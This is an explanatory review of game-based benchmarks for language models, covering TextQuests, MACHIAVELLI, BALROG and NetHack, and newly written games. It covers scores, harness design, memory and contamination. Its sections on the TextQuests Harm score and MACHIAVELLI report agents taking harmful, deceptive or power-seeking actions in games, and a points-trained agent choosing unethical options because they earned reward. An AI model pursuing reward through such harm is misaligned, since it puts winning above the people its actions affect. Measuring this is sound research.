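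Besides solutions, the hints reveal which puzzles exist, which objects will matter later and which obstacles are not worth the player's time. A player with the *Wishbringer* booklet knows from the first step that the umbrella is useful. Without the booklet, the player has to carry everything, come back for things later or guess. So some of the gain comes from better choices about where to go and what to keep, rather than from better puzzle-solving.

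The runs without hints are hard to interpret because models may have read walkthroughs and hints for these games in training. People have shared them online for decades. A model that remembered a hint booklet word for word would gain nothing from seeing it again, so the large gaps in 2025 between scores with and without hints suggest that those models could not recall most of the booklets when they needed them. But a smaller gap in a newer model could mean either that it solves puzzles better or that it has memorised more. Changing the facts of the games, as Aiken's harness can do with *Zork*, would help to distinguish these explanations.

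### Restoring the game and playing for longer

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 got more than 10 percentage points further with the restore command than without it, and Grok 3 mini got 6 points further. Phan and colleagues conclude that more capable models benefit more, which is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it.

A gain of 10 points is substantial, equal to about a sixth of Gemini 2.5 Pro's progress with hints and more than two fifths of its progress without them. In one transcript, a model used the command to try several approaches to the same puzzle.

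The command helps most when a model detects that something has gone wrong. A death is obvious, and the model can restore the step before it. A dead state is harder to escape, because the model has to recognise that it can no longer win, find the mistake in its record and restore the right step, which could be hundreds of steps earlier. Going back also erases any progress made since then.

Phan and colleagues continued the runs of five models to 800 steps.

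| Model | Without hints, 500 steps | Without hints, 800 steps | With hints, 500 steps | With hints, 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 41.2% | 71.2% | 75.1% |
| o3 | 30.9% | 35.7% | 60.4% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 25.4% | 60.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.7% | 27.4% | 57.2% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.9% | 21.1% | 42.1% | 45.1% |

Without hints, GPT-5 gained 7.6 points per 100 steps over the first 500 steps and 1.1 per 100 after that. Phan and colleagues call the later gains minimal and therefore set the limit at 500 steps. But GPT-5 mini gained 5.2 points after step 500, which increased its progress by a third.

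The results with hints suggest that lack of time was not the main problem for these models. GPT-5 gained only 3.9 of the remaining 28.8 points in 300 more steps. It seems to have been stuck even though it had the hint booklet's answers in its context window and could use the restore command to return to any earlier position.

This may no longer be true of the best models. In the Jericho runs described above, GPT-6 Astra kept gaining points long after its first 100 steps, so a limit that lowered GPT-5's score very little could lower a newer model's score much more.

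### The matchbook and the cliff

Phan and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why models get stuck. They found that models increasingly lost track of earlier events as the record grew, often beyond 100,000 tokens. Models acted as if they had picked up objects when they had not, or walked in circles. They also became more likely to repeat old actions than to form new plans, a tendency Google's developers had also noticed when Gemini played *Pokémon*. Phan and colleagues also report that all the leading models of the time had trouble in the maze of *Zork I*.

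In *Zork I*, for example, the player needs a matchbook to light some candles. The model dropped the matchbook in the Atlantis Room, but when it looked for it later, it confidently recalled leaving it in the Studio, in a different part of the underground.

The answer was in the model's context window, but searching for the word "matchbook" is not enough to find it. When a player drops something in *Zork I*, the game replies "Dropped." without repeating the name of the room. The model therefore has to find the command that dropped the matchbook, read backwards to the last room it entered, and check that it did not later pick the matchbook up again or restore an earlier position.

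*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* misdescribes this failure as a model claiming that it still held a matchbook it had dropped hundreds of turns earlier. The model in TextQuests had kept track of the fact that it no longer had the matchbook, but it misremembered the matchbook's location.

The other example is the cliff in *Wishbringer*, which most models climbed but struggled to get back down. Suppose, as an invented example, that the way up is west, up, north-west, up. To get down, the player reverses the order and replaces each direction with its opposite: down, south-east, down, east. A player who replaces the directions but forgets to reverse their order would wrongly start with east. ChatGPT had similar trouble with reversed routes in 2023, but it had only read about the moves, while these models had made them.

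Phan and colleagues see the cliff as evidence that models have a fundamental difficulty building and using a mental map. A map would help, but the player can get back down without one by copying four or five directions from the record and reversing them. Any of these models could probably reverse such a list if asked. The models more likely failed because they did not realise that this was the task, or could not pick out the right moves from a long record. Using the restore command to return to the foot of the cliff is a poor alternative because it would also undo everything the player had done at the top.

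In both examples, the harness had kept all the information the model needed, so they are better evidence of a weakness in the model than the lapses in SmartPlay, where the prompt contained only the last few steps. Phan and colleagues do not report how many runs failed because a model forgot an object or could not reverse a route, so it is unclear how much more progress a model would make without these mistakes.

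### Scores since 2025

The Center for AI Safety still uses TextQuests on its AI Dashboard, a website that ranks leading models. When the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* introduced the dashboard in late 2025, the text ranking averaged five tests, which covered coding, systems administration, expert reasoning, abstract reasoning and text adventures. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first and Claude Opus 4.5 second.

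A copy of the dashboard from late 2026 averages each model's scores on TextQuests and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. The average is 66.5% for Gemini 4 Argon, 66.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 27.7% for GPT-5.

We can't work out a model's TextQuests score from these averages, because each one combines two scores. If Gemini 4 Argon averaged 66.5%, its two scores add up to 133, so its TextQuests score could be anything from 33% to 100%. GPT-5's two scores add up to 55.4, so its TextQuests score could be as high as 55.4%. We therefore can't be certain from the averages alone that Gemini 4 Argon plays these games better than GPT-5 did.

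The 37.8% that GPT-5 reached on TextQuests in 2025 very probably understates what current models can do, given how far models have come on similar games. Claude Opus 5.5 has achieved perfect scores on *Zork I*, one of the 25 games in TextQuests, without hints or a restore command.

### The Harm score

TextQuests also records how models behave. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues had labelled actions in the same games in 2021, in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, according to whether they were harmful and to what degree. Phan and colleagues add up the degrees of all the harmful actions in a run and average the totals over the 25 games:

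H(g) = the sum of the degrees of harm of all harmful actions in game g

average Harm = [H(1) + H(2) + … + H(25)] / 25

The labels mark *pro tanto* harm, meaning an action counts as harmful in some respect even if there is a good reason for it. Killing an attacker in self-defence, for example, still adds to the score.

Harm is a total rather than a percentage, so it grows as a model plays for longer. GPT-5's score without hints was 17.2 after 500 steps and 26.2 after 800, although its rate hardly changed (3.4 and 3.3 per 100 steps). Phan and colleagues recommend dividing by the number of steps when comparing runs of different lengths. But the rate can also change during a run. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the second-lowest Harm score of the five models in the longer test after 500 steps (15.9) and the highest after 800 (39.8), because its rate rose to about 8 per 100 over the last 300 steps.

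Harm partly reflects how far a model gets, since many adventures require the player to fight or steal. Across the 22 models, the correlation between progress and Harm is about 0.5 without hints and 0.7 with them. Llama 4 Scout had both the least progress and the lowest Harm score in both modes, so its low Harm score is weak evidence that it behaves well.

However, progress only partly explains the Harm scores. The hints nearly doubled the models' average progress, from 18.9% to 36.7%, while average Harm rose only from 16.0 to 16.9. Without hints, Grok 4 and o3 both completed about 31% of the checkpoints, but Grok 4's Harm score was 30.4 and o3's was 18.7. With hints, Grok 4's Harm score was again much higher than o3's.

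Some high Harm scores may result from clumsy play. The score sums every harmful action, so each repeated attack on the same character raises it, as does an attack the model undoes by restoring the game. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made little progress in either mode, but its Harm score was 22.8 without hints and 10.6 with them. A gap that large in a single pair of runs suggests that loops or luck can affect the score a great deal.

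TextQuests Harm is one of six tests in the Risk Index on the Center's dashboard, which is scored from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning safer models. The others cover dangerous biology questions, resistance to manipulation by users, overconfidence, lying under pressure, and the choice-based games of MACHIAVELLI. Two of the six, TextQuests Harm and MACHIAVELLI, are set in fictional games. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average, 33.6, and Gemini 3 Pro was ninth despite leading the text ranking.

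TextQuests Harm counts the actions a model takes that people have labelled as harmful. The Center for AI Safety describes it as a measure of how likely a model is to take intentionally harmful actions, but the count doesn't measure probability or intent. A model may attack a character out of cruelty, because the booklet implies that it has to, or because it has found no other way to progress.

The prompt also matters, because it casts the model as the player of a text-based game whose goal is to finish, and it includes no instruction to avoid harm. A person who kills the troll in *Zork I* under those conditions has done nothing wrong, and we would learn little about how they treat other people. The same is true of a model that can tell a game from a real task.

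Harm in a game is more informative when it is unnecessary. If two models have the same instructions and make the same progress, but one robs and attacks many more characters, they differ in how they act when nobody has asked for restraint. To measure this, a tester could subtract the harm in the least harmful solution of each game and count repeated attempts once. The tester would also need to check whether models with high scores on this measure do more harm in realistic work. The dashboard puts such tests side by side, but an average of the six can't show whether they do.

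### Points and ethics in MACHIAVELLI

MACHIAVELLI, introduced by Pan, Chan and colleagues (2023) in *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?*, focuses on the conflict between winning and behaving well. It consists of 134 choice-based games with more than half a million scenes, most of them about dealings with other people. In such games, a harmful choice is rarely an accident of wording, and the player can usually pick another option.

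The researchers used a language model to label the scenes because human labelling on that scale would have been very expensive. They report that the model's labels were better than those of the people they had hired. They used the labels to calculate how often a player seeks power, reduces other characters' well-being, or breaks ethical rules, for example by deceiving someone. The games also award points for reaching goals, so each player has one score for success and several for conduct.

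The researchers compared GPT-4 and other language models with DRRN, a small reinforcement-learning program previously trained on Jericho. DRRN, trained only to collect points, behaved less ethically than a player choosing at random, because harmful choices often earned points in these games. Instructing a language model to behave morally reduced the harm it did but also lowered its score somewhat. They concluded that there is some tension between reward and ethical conduct, but that an agent can be both competent and moral.

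The strength of the tension depends partly on the games' writers. A player that maximises points will learn to betray if the writer rewards betrayal with a throne, but not if the betrayal is discovered and punished. The DRRN result is therefore good evidence that training on points alone produces harmful conduct wherever such conduct earns points. It is much weaker evidence about how often harm is rewarded outside these stories, or about what a language model would do there without such training.

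## BALROG: NetHack and other games described in text

*Zork I* has the same rooms and puzzles every time, so a model can do well by remembering a walkthrough. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) collects six games that generate new levels or puzzles for each run. The paper was presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

| Game | The player's task | Steps to finish, roughly | Time people need to master it |
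|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | Follow a short instruction, such as going to a blue ball and then picking up a grey key | 10 | Seconds |
| TextWorld | Find a treasure, cook a meal or find a coin in a large house | 100 | Minutes |
| Crafter | Survive in a wilderness and make tools | 1,000 | Hours |
| Baba Is AI | Solve puzzles by pushing blocks of words that spell out the rules | 100 | Hours |
| MiniHack | Get through mazes, fights and puzzles built from parts of NetHack | 100 | Hours |
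| NetHack | Retrieve an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon | 10,000 to 100,000 | Years |

In BabyAI, Baba Is AI and MiniHack, a run scores 100 if the player completes the task and 0 otherwise. Crafter and TextWorld give partial credit, and NetHack has its own measure, explained below. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six games' scores.

The harness gives the model the rules, a list of actions with short descriptions and the last 16 observations. If the model answers with an invalid action, the harness reports the error and makes a default move, such as waiting or going north. A badly worded command can therefore waste a turn in the middle of a fight.

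### How a grid becomes sentences

Only TextWorld was originally a text game. The other five take place on a grid of squares, which a program called a wrapper describes in words. For BabyAI, the wrapper fills in templates to produce lines such as "a blue box 3 steps right". For Crafter, BALROG reuses the wrapper from SmartPlay.

Some wrappers leave out spatial information. In Crafter, a model may read that a tree is three steps to the north-west, but not how many of those steps are north and how many are west. The Baba Is AI wrapper gives both numbers but not where the edges of the grid are.

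Even with a complete description, the model has to work out things that a person would see at once. In one Baba Is AI puzzle, the key is one step to the right of the player and two down, and the ball is two steps to the right and three down. The model has to subtract the two positions to find that the ball is diagonally next to the key. The numbers change whenever the player moves, so the model can't simply combine an old description with a new one.

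For NetHack and MiniHack, the harness adds a map made of keyboard characters. The map restores the layout, but a language model reads it as one long string, in which vertically adjacent squares are a full row of characters apart. The harness also removes the player's health and possessions from older observations to save space.

Text can also include information that other formats leave out. ICLR's *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* reports that programs that don't use language often receive only part of the game's menus, or none of them. These programs may be unable to detect that a menu is open.

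### NetHack and how BALROG measures progress in it

To win NetHack, the player must descend through more than 50 dungeon levels to find the Amulet of Yendor, carry it back to the surface, cross several more worlds, and offer it at the altar of their god. Players call this ascending.

The game creates a new dungeon each time. Death is permanent, so a player who dies starts again with a new character and has nothing like the restore command in TextQuests. The game has hundreds of kinds of monsters and objects, many of which affect one another. For example, drinking a potion of paralysis is dangerous, but a player who has identified one can throw it at a monster. According to *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026), enthusiasts commonly read the game's source code to learn how to win.

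Programs have long struggled with the game too. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus report in *NetHack is Hard to Hack* that in a 2021 contest, the median score of programs with hand-written rules was more than four times that of neural networks.

NetHack awards points, but they are a poor measure of progress because a winning player may have a few hundred thousand or several million. Paglieri and colleagues instead used records of human games to calculate how often people who reached a given point went on to win:

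progress = the larger of P(win | dungeon level d) and P(win | experience level e)

Here d is the deepest dungeon level the player reached, and e is the highest experience level, which rises mainly through fighting. The starting position counts as 0% and ascending as 100%.

Suppose people won 8% of the games in which they reached dungeon level 10, and 5% of those in which they reached experience level 8. A model that reached both would score 8%, the larger of the two percentages.

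The best single run in the 2024 tests, by Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached dungeon level 3 and experience level 4. The model's five runs averaged 0.48% with a standard error of 0.48. The average and standard error can be equal only if four of the runs scored zero, so the best run must have scored 5 × 0.48, or 2.4%.

The 2.4% describes people's chance of winning, not Gemini's. People often reach a given depth with good equipment and a plan. A model that hurries down the stairs with a weak character gets the same credit for depth, even though it will probably die soon.

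### Scores in 2024, with and without images

Paglieri and colleagues ran the games with text alone, then ran all of them except TextWorld again with an added picture of the current position. The table shows progress in percent.

| Game | GPT-4o, text | GPT-4o, text and image | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, text | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, text and image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 77.6 | 62.0 | 68.0 | 82.0 |
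| Crafter | 33.1 | 26.8 | 32.7 | 37.3 |
| Baba Is AI | 33.7 | 18.6 | 37.5 | 34.5 |
| MiniHack | 10.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| NetHack | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Average of these five | 30.9 | 22.6 | 30.8 | 35.5 |
| TextWorld | 39.3 | – | 42.1 | – |
| Average of all six | 32.3 | – | 32.6 | – |

With text alone, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were about equally good. Both did fairly well in BabyAI and made almost no progress in NetHack, where only one of GPT-4o's five runs scored above zero. The reasoning model o1-preview had the highest NetHack average, 1.57%, about one percentage point above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with five runs each the difference has a standard error of about 0.7 points. BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* page lists another reasoning model, o1-mini, at 0.36%, no better than GPT-4o.

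GPT-4o performed clearly worse when it was given images. In BabyAI, Crafter and Baba Is AI, it still had the full text description, so it must have used that information less well. In NetHack and MiniHack, the image replaced the character map, so the comparison there is between two kinds of map.

Paglieri and colleagues conclude that models perform much worse with images, but not every model did. Llama 3.2 90B dropped by 9.5 points on the five games, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 4.7. The researchers suggest that Claude benefited from its training in using computers, which requires a model to act on what it sees on a screen.

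The published averages are also not directly comparable, because the text average covers six games and the image average covers five. Gemini 1.5 Pro seems to improve from 21.0% to 25.8% with images, but its text average includes a zero in TextWorld, where Google's interface kept rejecting the harmless game text as unsafe. On the five games played both ways, its score barely changed, from 25.2% to 25.8%.

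### Where the models failed

In BabyAI, the models had trouble putting one object next to another. In MiniHack, they let monsters corner them, and no model solved any of the boulder-pushing puzzles, which one wrong push can make unsolvable. In Crafter, they could collect wood and fight but did not learn to build shelters against the monsters that come at night.

Paglieri and colleagues also found that the models explored badly. In TextWorld's coin game, models returned to rooms they had already searched and missed others. GPT-4o found the coin in only one of 20 attempts.

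The harness probably contributed to this failure. The house has 40 rooms and the shortest route to the coin takes 20 steps, but the harness shows the model only its last 16 observations. Even a perfect player would lose the record of the first rooms before reaching the coin, so the result doesn't show how well GPT-4o explores when it can read its whole history.

The size of the games matters too. GPT-4o did much better on the TextWorld games in TALES, which have at most 12 rooms, than on those in BALROG, which have 13 to 40.

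### What models know about NetHack and what they do

Models sometimes played NetHack in ways that seemed to contradict their own answers about the game. For example, GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food, although it described rotten food as very dangerous when asked. Paglieri and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing gap".

To study it, they asked seven models five questions in a separate chat, each about an action players should avoid, and judged whether each model recognised this. They then checked whether the model had avoided the action in its own games. Not every model got into every situation, so the last column counts only the models that did.

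| Question | Correct answer | Models that recognised the danger | Models that made the mistake in play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does eating rotten food have consequences? | It can cause blindness, hallucinations or death | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Does eating too much have consequences? | The character can choke to death | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| What happens if you go up the stairs on level 1? | The game ends at once | 3 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
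| Should you use a wand of invisibility on a monster? | No, it becomes harder to fight | 6 of 7 | 1 of 1 |
| Should you pray to an angry god? | No, the god will punish you | 7 of 7 | 1 of 2 |

The first question gives the clearest evidence of a gap between what the models know and what they do, because every model recognised the danger and most ate the food anyway. The stairs give weaker evidence. Six models left the dungeon and ended their game, but four of them had not recognised the danger when asked, so they may not have known the rule. The other two, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B, knew it and left anyway.

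Knowledge may still have helped. When a model had recognised the danger and later got into the situation, it made the mistake in nine of 17 cases. When it had not recognised the danger, it made the mistake in six of seven. These numbers are small and come from models of very different strength, so they are only weak evidence.

The questions are also easier than the game. Asking whether rotten food has consequences suggests that it does, but a player about to eat gets no such hint from the game. The player has to consider whether the food is safe and remember how long ago the monster died, which may be more than 16 observations back. The harness could therefore explain some of the poisonings. It is a less plausible explanation for deaths from overeating, since models ignored a warning against this in their prompt.

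### NetHack results in 2026

The BALROG leaderboard accepts new models in the standard harness and new harnesses for existing models, and its maintainers update it every Monday. In July 2026, *AutoMem* (2026) listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Thinking, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 among the leaderboard's top models. All three are older than GPT-6 Astra. Most of the recent progress in NetHack has come from changes to the harness.

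Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, measured one such change while keeping the models the same. They wrote 78 skills for NetHack, small programs such as "explore" or "fight_melee" that carry out many moves by themselves. Each of 14 models played with basic commands, with skills, or with both.

| Average of 14 models | Basic commands | Both | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
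| Progress | 0.69% | 1.88% | 1.98% |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |

GPT-5 was the strongest of these models. With skills, its progress rose from 1.78% to 4.64%, and it reached dungeon level 4 in 84% of games, up from 3%. The gain comes entirely from the harness, and the skills now do part of what the test was meant to measure. For example, a model that calls "explore" no longer has to find its own way around a level.

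Skills also fail in situations their programmers did not foresee. In one game, GPT-5 was in a vault where a guard demanded that it drop its gold, and no skill could do this. After several useless calls, it dropped the gold with basic commands, walked out and went back to "explore". It could do this only because it had both skills and basic commands in that game.

Cupiał and colleagues then trained two small models on NetHack with reinforcement learning, which allows a comparison between improving the model and improving the harness. These are the results for Qwen-3.5-4B.

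| | Basic commands | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.29% | 1.49% |
| After training | 1.94% | 4.36% |

Skills alone added 1.20 points and training alone added 1.65, but both together added 4.07, more than the sum of 2.85, so there is no single correct way to divide the gain between model and harness. The comparison also somewhat favours skills, because the models made the same number of decisions in training and one skill can cover many moves. Even so, a trained model with about 4 billion parameters came close to untrained GPT-5 using the same skills.

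Memory is another part of the harness that affects results. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents, which can write files and run programs, a complete log of their actions and the game's responses as they played NetHack. The agents searched the log with code instead of reading it all. With the log, they scored up to 2.2 times as high as the same kind of agent without it. The best single game scored 25.7%, compared with 20.6% for the previous best published game.

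An agent in this study also reached 40.8%, but under easier conditions. It played five games in a row in the same dungeon and kept its log between games, so it could look up where the stairs and dangers were. Like the retries in Reflexion, this setup measures how well an agent uses what it learned about a place in earlier attempts.

Kenny (2026) reports in *An LLM Beat NetHack* that GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on a public server on September 21, 2026, after 37,140 turns. Kenny believes this is the first recorded win by a language model. The model won on its third attempt, playing a dwarven Valkyrie, one of the easier characters.

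Kenny had spent months trying to design the right harness by hand, and earlier models had struggled in it. GPT-6 Astra wrote its own harness, without any code from Kenny. This harness kept notes in files, sent several moves at once and used small programs for tedious tasks. The model could also consult the game's source code.

This win is hard to attribute to the model or the harness alone, because the model built the harness. To separate their effects, a tester could give the same harness to an older model, and test GPT-6 Astra in BALROG's standard harness with its 16 observations. If the older model also got far, the programs and notes would explain much of the result. But writing them was a long and difficult task, and it required an ability that an agent can't use in BALROG's standard harness.

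Ryan and colleagues, who work at the software-testing company Antithesis, describe the wins by AI and earlier bots as narrow and partly due to lucky dungeons and easy characters. GPT-6 Astra won one of three games, which is too few to show how often it would win. The Antithesis system finds a way to win within five minutes in nearly 80% of dungeons, but it searches through many continuations of a game, so it can drop one in which the character dies and pursue another. The two results are not comparable because GPT-6 Astra could not undo its mistakes.

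### Random levels and memorised solutions

NetHack generates new levels for each game, with the stairs, monsters and treasures in different places, so no fixed list of commands completes it. This protects well against one kind of contamination, since GPT-6 Astra cannot have won by repeating the commands from someone else's game.

A model can still have learned a lot about NetHack in training. The questionnaire shows that models had picked up many of the rules by 2024, and the same rules apply in every dungeon. Paglieri and colleagues say random generation prevents test material from leaking, which is true of particular levels but not of strategy. BALROG neither measures nor removes the advantage that a model trained on the players' wiki has over a newcomer.

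The protection also depends on how testers choose the dungeons. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), in which a model repeatedly revises its own harness, uses a new random seed for each evaluation. *AutoMem* uses a fixed list of ten seeds, from 42 to 51. A fixed list makes comparisons fairer because every version of an agent faces the same dungeons, but anyone who keeps adjusting a harness on those ten dungeons may end up with one that suits them especially well.

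Random levels also make scores noisier, since one character may find good armour early and another may meet a deadly monster. BALROG's standard five games of NetHack are too few to average out this luck. In a fixed adventure, testers can label the same checkpoints for every player, and differences between runs come mostly from the model. Testers who also want to remove the advantage of prior reading need a game whose rules and story are new to the model.

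## Games written for the test: AgentOdyssey and a ten-room dungeon

Walkthroughs of famous text games have been online for decades, so a model's score on one of these games may reflect recall as well as problem solving. Leaving solutions out of the prompt does not remove them from the model's training data, though Gerrits argued that running *Zork I* this way would test genuine problem solving. Testers can check separately whether a model already knows the solution, change the facts of a famous game, choose an obscure one or write a new one.

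### Checking whether a model knows a game

The simplest way to check whether a model has memorized a game is to ask about it. When Tsai and colleagues asked ChatGPT about *Zork I*, it made up a walkthrough. But a model that answers wrongly may still have memorized something useful, because a particular scene may bring out details that a general question does not.

Testers can also search a model's reasoning for facts that the game has not yet revealed. Cui and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a grue, a monster that lurks in the dark in *Zork I*, before one appeared in the game's text. So its training data included text about the game, but this doesn't show that the model had learned how to finish it. With reasoning switched on, it averaged only 12.2% of the points in 100 steps.

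*lmgame-Bench* compared models' answers in *Ace Attorney*, a courtroom game, with transcripts fans had posted online. Models whose wording was closer to the transcripts tended to score higher. This correlation alone didn't prove recall, since a stronger model may both remember more text and reason better. The testers then masked names, paraphrased the text and made the models reason before answering. The correlation disappeared, which suggests that recall had affected the original ranking, although the extra reasoning may also have changed the ranking.

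A fourth check is to ask the model about specific situations in a game. *FlashAdventure* (2025), a test with 34 browser adventures that agents play with a mouse, did this for one game of each type. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no sign of knowing the games. GPT-4o mixed prior knowledge with made-up details in its answers to three of ten questions. In one case, it knew something specific to the game but did not act on it when playing.

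Partial knowledge of a game can therefore help less than one might expect. Each command in a walkthrough works only from the right position, so the player has to recall it at the right moment and recover from mistakes. Jericho's games are well documented, yet GPT-6 Astra never reached the maximum score in 29 of the 54, even with 500 steps. With a complete guide to *Zork I*, o3-pro still earned only 63% of the points.

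How much knowledge helps also depends on what makes a game hard. *FlashAdventure* gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a list of the necessary subtasks in two games. In a Sherlock Holmes mystery, the model reached every checkpoint in 758 steps with the list, but only one checkpoint in 1,000 steps without it. In an escape game that required recognising complex patterns, it did not reach the first checkpoint even with the list.

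### How AgentOdyssey makes and scores its games

*AgentOdyssey* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, June 2026) presents a program that generates long text games, and uses six games made with it instead of famous ones. The program starts from a game that the researchers designed. A language model, GPT-5 for these six games, then adds new places, objects, characters and rules, and a new story. Some rules determine what a command does, and others change the world without any action by the player. In *Saltglass*, for example, gusts of wind can blow small objects into a neighbouring area.

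The program runs each game with simple players, such as one that acts at random, and repairs any errors. But a game can run without errors and still be impossible to finish. The researchers had an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, generate three games. All three ran for 300 steps, but one had a main quest that no player could complete.

Zhang and colleagues checked that each game was new to the models by asking them multiple-choice questions about its recipes, map and rules before play. They discarded any game on which the models scored too well, and interpret low scores on the rest as a sign of little or no contamination. On *Remnant*, the game they studied most closely, GPT-5 scored 30% to 37%, compared with 24% for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. GPT-5 could probably guess some answers from general knowledge, such as what goes into a mushroom stew.

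Five measures track what a player achieves.

| Measure | What it counts | Ability it should reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Main quest | Completed stages of the story, in a fixed order | Planning a long task and keeping track of it |
| Side quests | Completed errands, such as collecting five threads | Leaving the main task and returning to it |
| Exploration | Areas visited | Finding new places |
| Crafting | Different objects made | Learning and using recipes |
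| Defeats | Different characters beaten | Learning to fight |

The main quest decides the ranking, and the sum of the other four breaks ties. The researchers also measure how varied a player's commands are:

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log N

where N is the number of available types of command and pᵢ is the share of steps on which the player used type i. *Remnant* has 22 types. A player who uses all of them equally often scores 1, one who alternates between two scores 0.22, and one who repeats a single type scores 0.

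### Memory methods and results

The main comparison is between ways of remembering earlier steps:

- whole history: the model reads everything that has happened so far;
- recent steps: it reads only the last five;
- retrieval: the harness stores every step in a database and shows the model the five entries that seem most relevant;
- training during play: the harness adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to its own experience.

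The table shows the main-quest stages each agent completed in one run of up to 500 steps per game. The retrieval and training agents also received the last five steps. The first three result columns are for GPT-5. The last is for Qwen3-4B, because training during play requires access to the model's weights.

| Game (stages) | Whole history | Retrieval | Recent steps | Training (Qwen3-4B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
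| *Remnant* (24) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| *Mark* (17) | 17 | 11 | 11 | 7 |
| *Metropolis* (21) | 9 | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| *Saltglass* (8) | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| *Quarantine* (28) | 13 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| *Robot Kingdom* (21) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average share | 47.7% | 30.0% | 24.1% | 19.3% |

In every game, GPT-5 did best when given the whole history. After playing *Remnant* this way, it answered 71% of the questions about the game correctly. But it processed about 52,000 tokens per step, 22 times as many as with only the last five steps. Another run, with the last 20 steps, completed only one stage but scored 21 on the other four measures combined, compared with 13 for the whole history, so a player can explore and craft a lot without advancing the story.

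One person played *Remnant* for 500 steps and completed nine stages, three times as many as GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model tested, was also well behind the person. Zhang and colleagues conclude that leading models are still below human level. Their results support this for *Remnant* but not for *Mark*, where a person and GPT-5 both completed all 17 stages. Only these two games had a human player, and each had just one, so the results can't show how much people vary.

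Neither reflection nor summarising helped GPT-5 or GPT-5 mini with the main quest of *Remnant*. When given the whole history, GPT-5 completed three stages, but only two if the harness also had it reflect on its experience or summarise it. GPT-5 mini dropped from two stages to one with either addition. With retrieval instead of the whole history, both models completed one stage whether or not they reflected or summarised. Zhang and colleagues suspect that reasoning models already reflect and summarise in their chains of thought.

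Part of this result has a simpler explanation. When GPT-5 was given the whole history, reflection more than doubled the tokens it processed per step, so its context window filled up and the run ended early. Summaries, however, made each step about 29% cheaper and raised GPT-5's total on the other four measures from 13 to 19. The notes in *Reflexion* helped much more, but that agent could retry the same task, which a player in *Remnant* can't do.

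Training during play gave mixed results. On *Mark*, Qwen3-4B completed seven stages when it was trained and shown its last five steps, and six when it was only shown the steps. One extra stage in a single run is weak evidence of a benefit, and the trained model's accuracy on questions about the game fell from 9% to 4%. The researchers attribute this drop to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages a model's earlier abilities.

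The transcripts also show problems that no memory method fixed. Agents left objects behind when the current task didn't require them, even if they were ingredients for something important later. They kept trying to leave an area during a fight, even after repeated messages that they couldn't. Many enemies follow a fixed pattern, such as waiting once and then attacking three times, but most agents never learned to exploit it. The game also lets players write notes with pen and paper, but no agent used this to record a recipe.

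### Derek James's dungeon

In *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited*, Derek James describes a much smaller game, built in April 2026 to test new models. The player must find a brass key, a silver key and a gold key in a ten-room dungeon and use them to unlock the final door.

The hardest puzzle is a round room that rotates. It has two openings, and the player can pass only where an opening lines up with the doorway of a neighbouring room. To rotate the room, the player has to find a handle and insert it into a crank two rooms away from the round room. When the player turns the crank, a grinding sound comes through the walls and a diagram beside the crank changes. Green marks on the diagram show the round room's open sides.

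If the mark for south is green, the round room is now open to the foyer on its south side, so a player in the foyer will find the north doorway open. To work this out, the player has to turn the crank, walk away, notice what has changed and connect it with an action taken several steps earlier. The player also has to picture the passage from the round room's side.

James's harness guides this process heavily. The model keeps a map, a list of hypotheses and a causal diagram of what affects what. Before each action, the harness prompts the model to consider which action would provide the most useful evidence. Afterwards, the model confirms, revises or drops its hypotheses.

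By mid-June, James had tested models up to Claude Opus 4.8, and all had failed. They often treated the diagram as the thing they had to change, or the crank as a way to open exits in its own room. Even those that connected the crank with the round room usually interpreted a green south mark as meaning they could go south from wherever they were. Some got through the round room by luck.

James's *Testing Fable 5 on Text Adventure Games* (July) compares a run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with one by Claude Fable 5. On turn 18, Sonnet 4.6 returned to the foyer and found the north doorway open. One turn later it correctly concluded that the crank controlled the round room, but it did not add this link to its causal diagram. This was a serious omission because the player needs the crank again later. Fable 5 added the correct link at about the same point in its run. James had changed the harness to make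 more use of Fable 5's own reasoning, so the improvement may not be due to the model alone.

By August, Fable 5 had worked out the round room in two of three runs but had not escaped from the dungeon. James, in *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, reports that Claude Opus 5 then became the first model to escape. It took 76 turns, while a perfect player needs 48.

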